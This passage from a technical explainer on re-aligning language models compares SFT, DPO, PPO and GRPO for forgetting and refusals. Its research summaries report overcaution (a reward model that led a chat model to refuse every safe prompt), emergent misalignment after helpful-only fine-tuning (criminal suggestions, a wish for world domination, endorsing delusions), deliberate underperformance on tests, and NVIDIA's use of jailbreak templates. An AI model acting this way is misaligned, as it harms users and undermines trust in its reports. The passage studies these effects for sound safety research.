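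The result changed when the model started with two humps, one already on the old knowledge and one in the wrong place for the new task. Reverse KL moved the second hump towards the target and left the first mostly unchanged. Forward KL stretched the second hump towards the target, then took probability from the first to help cover it, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the model with two humps because it already does many different things. When they moved the new task further away, however, reverse KL began to damage the old hump too.

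### How far the model moves and how much it forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the connection between drift and forgetting on real models. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. One set of runs used SFT and another used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no KL penalty. Because a badly chosen learning rate can make either method look bad, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

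With GRPO, scores on six unrelated language benchmarks hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. With SFT, the models reached similar scores on the new task only as their benchmark scores fell. This trade-off was worst in maths, where even small gains on the task came with a large drop on the benchmarks.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. A curve based only on KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Results from SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58% of the variation,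 depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test directly whether SFT itself caused the forgetting. They worked out which correct labels would change the network least and ran SFT on those. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate check, SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

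Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain why it drifts less. It samples answers from the current model, and it pushes probability away from wrong answers. A rival explanation had attributed the smaller drift to the use of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of the two differences by comparing four objectives on the science questions.

| Objective | Samples from the current model | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting and drift |
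|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Small |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Large |
| SFT | No | No | Large |

Training with SimPO, a preference method that compares right and wrong answers from a fixed dataset, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. 1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on fresh on-policy data, and it caused about as much forgetting as GRPO. These results suggest that adding bad examples to a fixed dataset won't by itself protect a re-aligned model's other abilities, but drawing the good examples from the model as it trains might.

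Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why drift on a new task disrupts old abilities. They also leave open whether the relation holds in the largest models.

### How large the losses can be

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of models. They used two Llama 3 chat models and two Qwen 2.5 ones, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, they used only the correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, as well as another maths benchmark and two safety datasets.

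The table gives the results for the larger model of each family, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
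| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, but it could severely damage other abilities. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training. It won none after SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, compared with 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzle. Lowering the SFT learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more training.

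GRPO here included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler reinforcement learning method learned the tasks less well than GRPO but also forgot little. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current model accounts for most of the protection against forgetting.

Their results suggest that a model can forget a lot even when it trains on its own answers. In one version of SFT, each model trained on correct answers it had written before training began. Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on general knowledge, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when it trained on the 70B model's answers. We would not expect this from the doctor's note example. One likely reason is that the answers become less on-policy as training changes the model. When the researchers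 had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched its usual score on the new task with mild forgetting or none. This takes less compute than sampling at every step and needs no change to the SFT loss.

KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well here than in *RL's Razor*. The correlation was 0.52 across all the models and tasks in a follow-up analysis. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on general knowledge, its KL divergence was three times as large with the 70B model's answers as with its own (9.2 against 3.0), but it forgot slightly less. A small KL divergence suggests less forgetting, but anyone who re-aligns a model still has to test its other abilities directly.

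### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Besides forgetting, researchers disagree about a related question, how far a newly taught skill extends. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became one side's slogan. They trained models on a navigation task and on a card game in which the player combines the cards' numbers to reach a target, then changed the rules or the visual appearance. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the unseen versions, while models trained with SFT did well on the rules they were trained on and poorly on others. However, they found that reinforcement learning still needed a round of SFT first to make the output format stable.

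Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They first reproduced the failure. Qwen2.5-7B, trained by SFT on puzzles with the commands up, down, left and right, solved 98% of similar puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands to letters or numbers.

They then showed the model the renamed commands but still accepted the original ones as correct, and it now succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it was ignoring the instructions. Every training prompt had contained the same instructions, so the model could learn to solve the puzzle without using them. When Lin and colleagues gave the commands random names in each training example and explained them in the prompt, success with unseen names rose from zero to between 84% and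 92%. A model trained by reinforcement learning after a brief round of SFT succeeded 55% to 76% of the time.

Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, which also required demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each answer. With both changes, SFT solved 40% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still did better in one condition, where Llama 3.1 8B had to combine five cards instead of four. The reinforcement learning baseline for Llama on Sokoban was weak, since the model solved only 43% even of the puzzles it had trained on. The demonstrations with reasoning came from a Qwen3 model already trained on each game with reinforcement learning.

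The amount of data is another confounder. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that a typical comparison gives SFT one correct answer per question, while reinforcement learning may sample eight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer per question did about as well as reinforcement learning in maths but worse on the other tests.

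The gap nearly closed when SFT used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It disappeared when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 answers with wrong results, to match the total number of answers from reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of these still contained sound steps. The larger datasets also included more examples of rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on the other tests.

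How well SFT generalised also depended on which model wrote the answers. With one answer per question, SFT generalised better from the answers of a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with reinforcement learning than from those of the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture did better than either. At the full data size, a mixture with 90% from the first model and 10% from the second generalised better than reinforcement learning. Because most of that data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned that way. It is weaker evidence that SFT could have achieved the same result without reinforcement learning.

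*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) avoids that dependence. The method starts from an expert's answer and has the model being trained rewrite it in small steps, with the expert's version in its context. It is more likely to keep a rewrite if the model assigns it a high probability. The content stays roughly the same, but the wording becomes the model's own. The model is then trained on the rewritten answers with ordinary SFT.

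On chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.3% before training, 61.8% after SFT on the original expert answers and 66.0% after SFT on the rewritten ones. Its average on five other benchmarks fell from 59.7% to 52.0% with the originals, but only to 58.6% with the rewrites. In a maths experiment with a smaller model, SFT on expert solutions lowered the score on hard problems from 31.5% to 24.3%, SFT on rewritten solutions raised it to 49.5%, and GRPO reached 45.7%. Rewrites made for a different model worked very badly, so the benefit came from the fit between the text and the model, not from better explanations alone.

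This is close to a controlled test of the claim that training on other people's answers causes the damage, because the loss function and the underlying solutions were the same. Rewriting the answers did not work equally well on every task. On medical questions, training on rewritten answers raised the score only one point above training on the originals. The average on other benchmarks still fell from 59.7% to 51.6%, compared with 35.3% after SFT on the originals. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. By the researchers' formula, the model must generate about 270,000 tokens to rewrite one demonstration of the maximum length.

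*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that handle images. It treats the gap as a data problem and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples. The slogan still describes what often happens when people run SFT on a small, uniform dataset written by another model, but these experiments contradict it as a claim about the SFT loss.

### From reasoning to refusals

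Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, science, puzzles and other tasks with answers that a program can check, so applying it to refusals is an inference. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their tests, but they reported only losses averaged over all the tests, and their training didn't aim to change refusals.

Safety training may cause less forgetting because it can draw on knowledge the model already has. The refusals that Bianchi and colleagues added hardly affected general ability, but the model that Xue and colleagues trained came to refuse nearly every school maths problem.

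Staying close to the starting model is also less clearly good in re-alignment, where someone objects to part of what that model does. Some drift is necessary for the model to learn the new refusals, while some comes from copying another writer's habits. If the results on reasoning carry over, a trainer could reduce the second kind by having the model write its own refusals and its own answers to harmless prompts, and by replacing them with newly generated ones during training.

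This only works if the model sometimes refuses. If it refuses a given kind of request once in a hundred tries and the trainer samples eight answers, the chance of getting at least one refusal is under 8%, so there is usually nothing good to reinforce. For a model stripped of its refusals, demonstrations from elsewhere may be the only practical way to begin. The finding by Lin and colleagues about fixed prompts also seems likely to carry over. A model that sees the same system prompt in every safety example may learn to ignore it and then fail to adjust when a different operator sets different rules.

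### Side effects on character

Models trained in the opposite direction, to comply with every request, provide more direct evidence. Some developers make these "helpful-only" models so that they can test for dangerous capabilities without refusals interfering. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined helpful-only versions of several Claude and Qwen models and found changes well beyond refusals.

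Some of the models showed emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training led to harmful behaviour on unrelated, innocent questions. The worst case was a version of Qwen3-32B, whose answers suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users and expressed a wish for world domination. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 showed much milder signs, mostly answers in favour of fewer restrictions so that it could help more. Many of the models also endorsed users' delusions, possibly because training them not to refuse also made them less likely to disagree.

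Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. Operators would want a model that refuses by default and stops only when told to. Two of the models often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given, which suggests that the training had changed what they did without changing how they described their values.

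Khursheed and colleagues trained their own helpful-only models and found many of the same problems. The models also became less warm. They were more likely to ignore a bereavement when a user mentioned it and then asked about something else. In control runs with the same amount of harmless data, the models still refused most harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so the content of the training was responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

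Training in English alone also reduced refusals in Chinese, including refusals on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. But a model that stops refusing may still give one-sided answers, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. One existing Qwen variant no longer refused political questions but often answered them with strongly pro-government claims.

The researchers reduced many of these problems by also training the models on a description of their intended character. The resulting models were less misaligned, expressed less regret and more often obeyed a system prompt that told them to refuse. They still tended to endorse delusions. One version of this training made models more likely to deliberately underperform on a test when doing well would have worked against a goal they had been given. The improvements were mostly limited to what the description spelled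 out, so the researchers had to specify each kind of behaviour they wanted.

These results don't show that SFT is especially prone to such side effects, because the training combined SFT with reinforcement learning. OpenAI found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning too, when it rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. The effect was strongest in a helpful-only model. Training a model to refuse more might also make it colder or more suspicious in general, but these experiments did not test that.

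The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the starting model. Khursheed and colleagues often found more emergent misalignment when they removed refusals from a base model than when they began with a finished chat model. This is a drawback of Lambert's advice to go back to the base model when removing over-refusal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. Two open-weight models fine-tuned on the same refusals may therefore generalize from them differently.

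## How a reward model works and what it adds

Unlike the SFT loss, a reward model can rank any two answers to a prompt, so training can favour a useful refusal over a curt one and make a dangerous answer less likely. But much of what people call preference training uses no reward model, and some of the advantages they credit to the reward model come from other parts of the process.

### From comparisons to a score

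A reward model is usually a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. A small added layer computes that number from the model's internal state at the end of the answer.

People can rarely say whether an answer deserves 1.3 or 1.7, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Learning scores from such choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as

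P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that the annotator prefers the first answer. Scores of 2 and 0 imply an 88% chance, and so do scores of 12 and 10, because only the difference matters. A score of zero therefore doesn't mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

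For each preference pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen answer is two points behind. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The model learns most from the pairs it ranks wrongly, because the strength of the update is proportional to the probability it gave to the wrong choice (12% in the first case and 88% in the last).

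Reward models overfit easily, and Lambert notes that trainers usually go through the data only once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers give 36 pairs, many of which share an answer. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfit when OpenAI shuffled the pairs into the dataset separately, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

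A pair records which answer won, but not by how much or why. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss so that strongly preferred answers had to score further ahead, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward model has to infer why an answer won and may pick up a wrong reason, such as a preference for longer answers. In *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), reward models trained on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless replies sometimes scored the rejected answer above the chosen one, so the researchers switched to a dataset designed to counter such biases.

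### Reward against drift

Training against a reward model usually aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result, which is that the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

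The probability of answer y to prompt x under the optimal policy π* is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(policy ‖ π*). The policy has no effect on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the policy matches π* exactly.

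Suppose a user asks which household chemicals react dangerously. The model can refuse flatly, give a safe partial answer by listing which products to keep apart, or explain how to make a toxic gas. The table applies the formula to this example with β = 1.

| | Flat refusal | Safe partial answer | Harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 2 | −3 | |
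| exp(reward) | 1 | 7.389 | 0.050 | |
| Probability × exp(reward) | 0.600 | 2.217 | 0.005 | 2.822 |
| Best policy | 0.213 | 0.786 | 0.002 | 1 |

The harmful answer becomes more than fifty times rarer. The flat refusal also becomes less likely, because the partial answer has a higher reward. A policy that always gave the partial answer would get more reward (2 instead of 1.57), but its KL divergence would be higher (1.20 instead of 0.53), so it would score lower on the whole objective (0.80 instead of 1.04).

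The choice of β can matter as much as the rewards. With β = 5, the three probabilities end at 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05, so the model still gives the harmful answer 5% of the time. With β = 0.5, it gives the partial answer 96% of the time and the harmful one almost never.

Because the formula multiplies the starting probabilities, a reward cannot make the policy give an answer that the reference model never gives. If the reference model has been stripped of its refusals and refuses once in a thousand tries, and a refusal earns five points more than any other answer, the best policy with β = 1 still refuses only 13% of the time. Halving β raises that to 96%.

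Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps the answers varied. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Their rewards come from programs that check the answer, which are harder to exploit than a learned score.

### Picking the best of several answers

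The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample several answers, score them and return the best. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI's WebGPT used this method. In rejection sampling, the trainer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers with the ordinary SFT loss, as Meta did for its Llama 2 chat models.

In the chemicals example, the best of four samples is a partial answer unless none of the four is one, which happens 0.7⁴ or 24% of the time. A harmful answer wins only if all four samples are harmful, which happens one time in 10,000. So the winners are 76% partial answers, 24% refusals and 0.01% harmful answers. This mix is close to the best policy for β = 1, and SFT on the winners would train the model toward it without reinforcement learning. Raising n has a similar effect to lowering β, because it selects more strongly for reward.

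Lambert suggests sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more, and describes two ways of choosing among them: keeping the best answer to each prompt, or keeping the highest-scoring answers in the whole dataset. The second method can favour easy prompts. In a small example with five prompts and four answers to each, it picks two answers to one prompt and none to another. It also compares scores between prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does nothing to make comparable. The training only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

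Keeping the best answer to each prompt can still select a bad one, because all the sampled answers may be bad. If a model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time, all four samples will be harmful in 66% of cases, and the trainer will fine-tune on one of them unless something else filters it out.

### PPO and GRPO

Rejection sampling trains the model only on the best sampled answers. Reinforcement learning uses every sampled answer, making good ones more probable and bad ones less probable. The size of the change depends on the advantage, which measures how much better an answer was than expected.

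Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard method when ChatGPT appeared. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A value model predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, and the advantage is the difference between the actual and predicted reward. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token. PPO therefore needs four models: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model.

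The trainer often takes several steps on the same batch, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers. PPO limits this movement with a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. For each token, it maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip keeps the ratio within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token from a good answer gets no further push once it has become 20% more probable, and a token from a bad answer gets none once it has become 20% less probable. This limits each round of updates, while the KL penalty limits the total drift over the whole run.

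GRPO removes the value model and uses the average reward of each group of samples as the expected reward:

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The table shows a group of four for the chemicals question.

| | Refusal | Partial answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Advantage | 0.14 | 1.26 | 0.14 | −1.54 |

Training makes the refusals slightly more likely because the harmful answer has lowered the average. In a group with two refusals and two partial answers, the same refusals would get an advantage of −1. If all four answers were identical refusals, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

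Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how spread out the scores are. Two answers scored 0 and 0.1 get the same advantages as two scored 0 and 10, so a trivial difference in wording can have as much effect on training as the difference between a refusal and instructions for making poison. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer starts safely and turns harmful near the end, the safe opening gets the same penalty as the harmful ending. PPO's value model could in principle find the point where the answer turned harmful, although Lambert says researchers have not settled on a good way to train one from a language model.

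### How DPO gets there from pairs

DPO trains directly on preference pairs but aims for the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by running the formula for that policy backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy being trained in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

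loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The chemicals example confirms the relation. The probability of the partial answer rose from 0.30 to 0.786, a log ratio of 0.96, and the probability of the refusal fell from 0.60 to 0.213, a log ratio of −1.04. The log ratios differ by 2, as do the rewards. This relation is why the paper's subtitle describes the language model as "secretly a reward model".

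DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and it updates the model more strongly when the model's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

The two methods share an optimum only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs cover the answers that matter. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, however slight the annotator's preference was. Lambert also notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more than the chosen one. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody has rated, and in safety work some of those could be harmful. In several later comparisons,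 DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning, though Lambert considers the data and the starting model far more important than the choice among DPO-like methods.

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which become less like the model's own answers as the model changes. Online DPO replaces them with new pairs during training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair for the DPO loss. Online DPO therefore needs a reward model but, like standard DPO, no value model.

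### Weighting the SFT loss by reward

Du and colleagues stay even closer to SFT, keeping its loss but multiplying each answer's term by exp(reward/β)/Z(x), so that answers with higher rewards count for more. Suppose the reference model writes 100 answers to the chemicals question, of which 60 are refusals, 30 are partial answers and 10 are harmful. With β = 1, their respective weights before dividing by Z(x) are 1, 7.39 and 0.05. After weighting, refusals make up 21.3% of the total, partial answers 78.6% and harmful answers 0.2%, the same shares as in the best policy.

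Like SFT, this method minimises forward KL, with the best policy as the target. Unlike PPO and GRPO, it never pushes directly against a harmful answer. The answer keeps a small positive weight, and its probability falls only because other answers gain more. Du and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a loss with negative weights can keep falling without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero, which can make training unstable.

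They compared their method with GRPO on two models with 3 billion parameters, using a reward model's scores on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GRPO scored slightly higher on average on Qwen2.5-3B (68.2 against 67.3), and the weighted method scored slightly higher on Llama 3.2 3B (61.5 against 60.3). The weighted method took about a quarter of GRPO's training time or less. The same reward model supplied both the training weights and the test scores, so both methods may have trained the models to fit its quirks. The answers also came from an existing dataset rather than the reference model, so the exact match in the chemicals example doesn't carry over.

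A separate test started from finished Llama 3 chat models, as most re-alignment does. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to harmlessness prompts against the dataset's preferred answers.

| Starting model | Won after DPO | Won after reward-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.2% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 51.5% |

The results are too uneven to show that one method is safer, and each is based on repeated samples of only 99 prompts. But they suggest that a modified SFT loss can compete with DPO when good scores are available.

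### Where the gains over SFT come from

These methods offer up to five things that plain SFT on demonstrations lacks. The table shows which component supplies each one and whether three alternatives can provide it without a trained reward model. In the table, an AI judge is an existing language model instructed to score answers, and the ratings for weighted SFT come from people.

| Gain over SFT | Component that supplies it | DPO on fixed pairs | SFT weighted by human ratings | GRPO with an AI judge |
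|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about bad answers | Rejected answers or low scores | Yes | Only by giving them less weight | Yes |
| Graded comparison | The ratings or scores | Partly, since pairs give only the order | Yes | Yes |
| Practice on the model's own answers | Repeated sampling | No | No | Yes |
| Use of prompts with no written answer | Sampling together with a scorer | No | No | Yes |
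| A limit on drift | The reference model | Yes | Only if the reference model wrote the answers | Yes, with a KL penalty |

Rejected answers or low scores provide the information about bad answers that the SFT loss lacks. Fixed preference pairs have an advantage over reinforcement learning because they can include harmful answers that the model no longer produces.

Training on the model's own answers seems to matter a great deal, and one set of experiments separates its effect from that of the reward model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real chat users. Every run used the same reward model to score answers, and the DPO runs differed mainly in how often the current model wrote new ones. The table gives win rates on the chat test AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.

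| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| DPO, all answers written before training | 53.2% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

Training with a reward model on a fixed set of answers roughly doubled the win rate. Sampling new answers during training added another 30 points, with no change to the reward model or the loss. Updating the sampling model every ten steps worked almost as well as updating it every step. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less, and which one scored higher depended on the test and the judge. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, GRPO scored higher than DPO with GPT-4o as the judge (54.3 against 50.4).

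The researchers found the same pattern in maths, where a program checked the answers instead of a reward model. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with fixed answers and to 57–59% with fresh ones. Fresh answers are therefore valuable with any reliable scorer. However, these tests measured chat and maths, and the benefit for refusals could be smaller, especially if the model rarely gives the kind of answer the trainer wants.

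Ordinary demonstrations can also be used to score answers. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had the model write eight answers to each prompt and rewarded each one for similarity in meaning to the demonstrated answer. They measured similarity with a small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after this training and 30.7% after both. All three used the same demonstrations, without preference pairs or a trained reward model.

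The comparison is imperfect because the SFT runs used different software and a learning rate ten times as high. SFT did better on some tests, including a coding benchmark after training on a second dataset. The similarity score may also be a problem for refusals, because a refusal to explain a poison shares a topic and many words with an explanation of it, and an embedding model might rate the two as fairly similar.

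A reward model also makes it possible to train on prompts that nobody has written answers to. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 demonstrations, then comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. In the last stage, the policy wrote the answers and the reward model scored them. Someone re-aligning a model could do the same with a large collection of borderline requests, as long as the scores remain accurate on them.

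The penalty that limits drift comes from the reference model and doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a trainer could add a similar penalty to SFT. The penalty also isn't the main reason reinforcement learning preserves old abilities, since most of that protection came from on-policy data in the earlier experiments on forgetting.

### When an AI judge does the scoring

An AI judge replaces the trained reward model, and the rest of the process stays the same. It is typically instructed to compare two answers for accuracy, relevance and depth, and to ignore their order and length. According to Lambert, such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of predicting preferences, but they are cheaper to set up. They also have biases. GPT-4, for example, favours longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

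Judges often prepare data for DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, used a language model to score several attempts at each task. It then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. DPO trained the agent on these pairs without further sampling or a trained reward model.

Some developers also do without a judge. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models, the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Lambert links this to a theory that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. The theory is somewhat at odds with the large benefit of fresh answers in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, though it concerns how to build a fixed dataset rather than whether to use one. This method is unlikely to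 work for refusals, because a larger model's answer to a harmful request may be more competent and therefore more harmful.

The scorer's quality matters more once it has to judge new answers throughout training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports online training of Qwen2.5-3B with two scorers of about half a billion parameters each. Results were substantially worse with a fine-tuned "weak teacher" than with a dedicated reward model. The size of the scorer probably doesn't explain the difference, but the loss function may explain part of it, because the two runs with the weak teacher also used modified versions of the DPO loss.

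The distinction between a judge and a reward model is also becoming less clear. Yu and colleagues trained a reward model that reads a written principle along with the prompt and several answers, reasons about them in text, and gives each answer a score. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for rankings close to reference rankings. In a case study, they used it to align a language model using only written principles as guidance, and reported that the model handled nuanced safety cases better without any new preference pairs. With a reward model like this, someone re-aligning a model could change the rule by editing a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

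## Designing a reward for refusals

A reward model is trained on comparisons its makers chose, and from these it learns when to score a refusal higher than an answer. Anyone who downloads the model inherits that standard, which may not be the one they want. Newer reward designs give the trainer more control, but they all rely on scorers that make mistakes, and training can magnify those mistakes.

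### Two kinds of preference pair

NVIDIA published its recipe for safety pairs in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. The pairs help train NVIDIA's reward model.

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Helpful | Needless refusal |

NVIDIA gets unsafe answers either by giving a model harmful prompts directly and keeping the answers that a safety classifier flags, or by wrapping the prompts in jailbreak templates, which are worded to get past refusals. It gets needless refusals by combining safe prompts with a template that makes the model refuse. Five open models write the candidate answers. After filtering, NVIDIA randomly picks one preferred and one rejected answer to each prompt.

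If every pair had a harmful prompt and a refusal as the preferred answer, the reward model could reach a low loss by giving all refusals a high score, whatever the prompt. Pairs with safe prompts remove this shortcut because the refusal is the rejected answer. With only safe prompts, the reward model could instead give every refusal a low score. The model has to take the prompt into account to rank both kinds of pair correctly.

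NVIDIA's main results table has no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the recipe worked. An accident at OpenAI gives better evidence that both kinds of pair matter. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a reward model that OpenAI trained on human ratings. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a badly rated refusal, so the dataset had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety examples were only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the chat model trained against it refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The researchers then replaced a weaker answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next model no longer refused everything.

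A downloaded reward model may have the same gap, and its makers may not have published the pairs. A user can check for the gap by scoring a helpful answer and a refusal to the same safe prompt. OpenAI's faulty reward model gave the two almost the same score.

### Grading answers against written rules

Human ratings also go out of date when the policy changes, and annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

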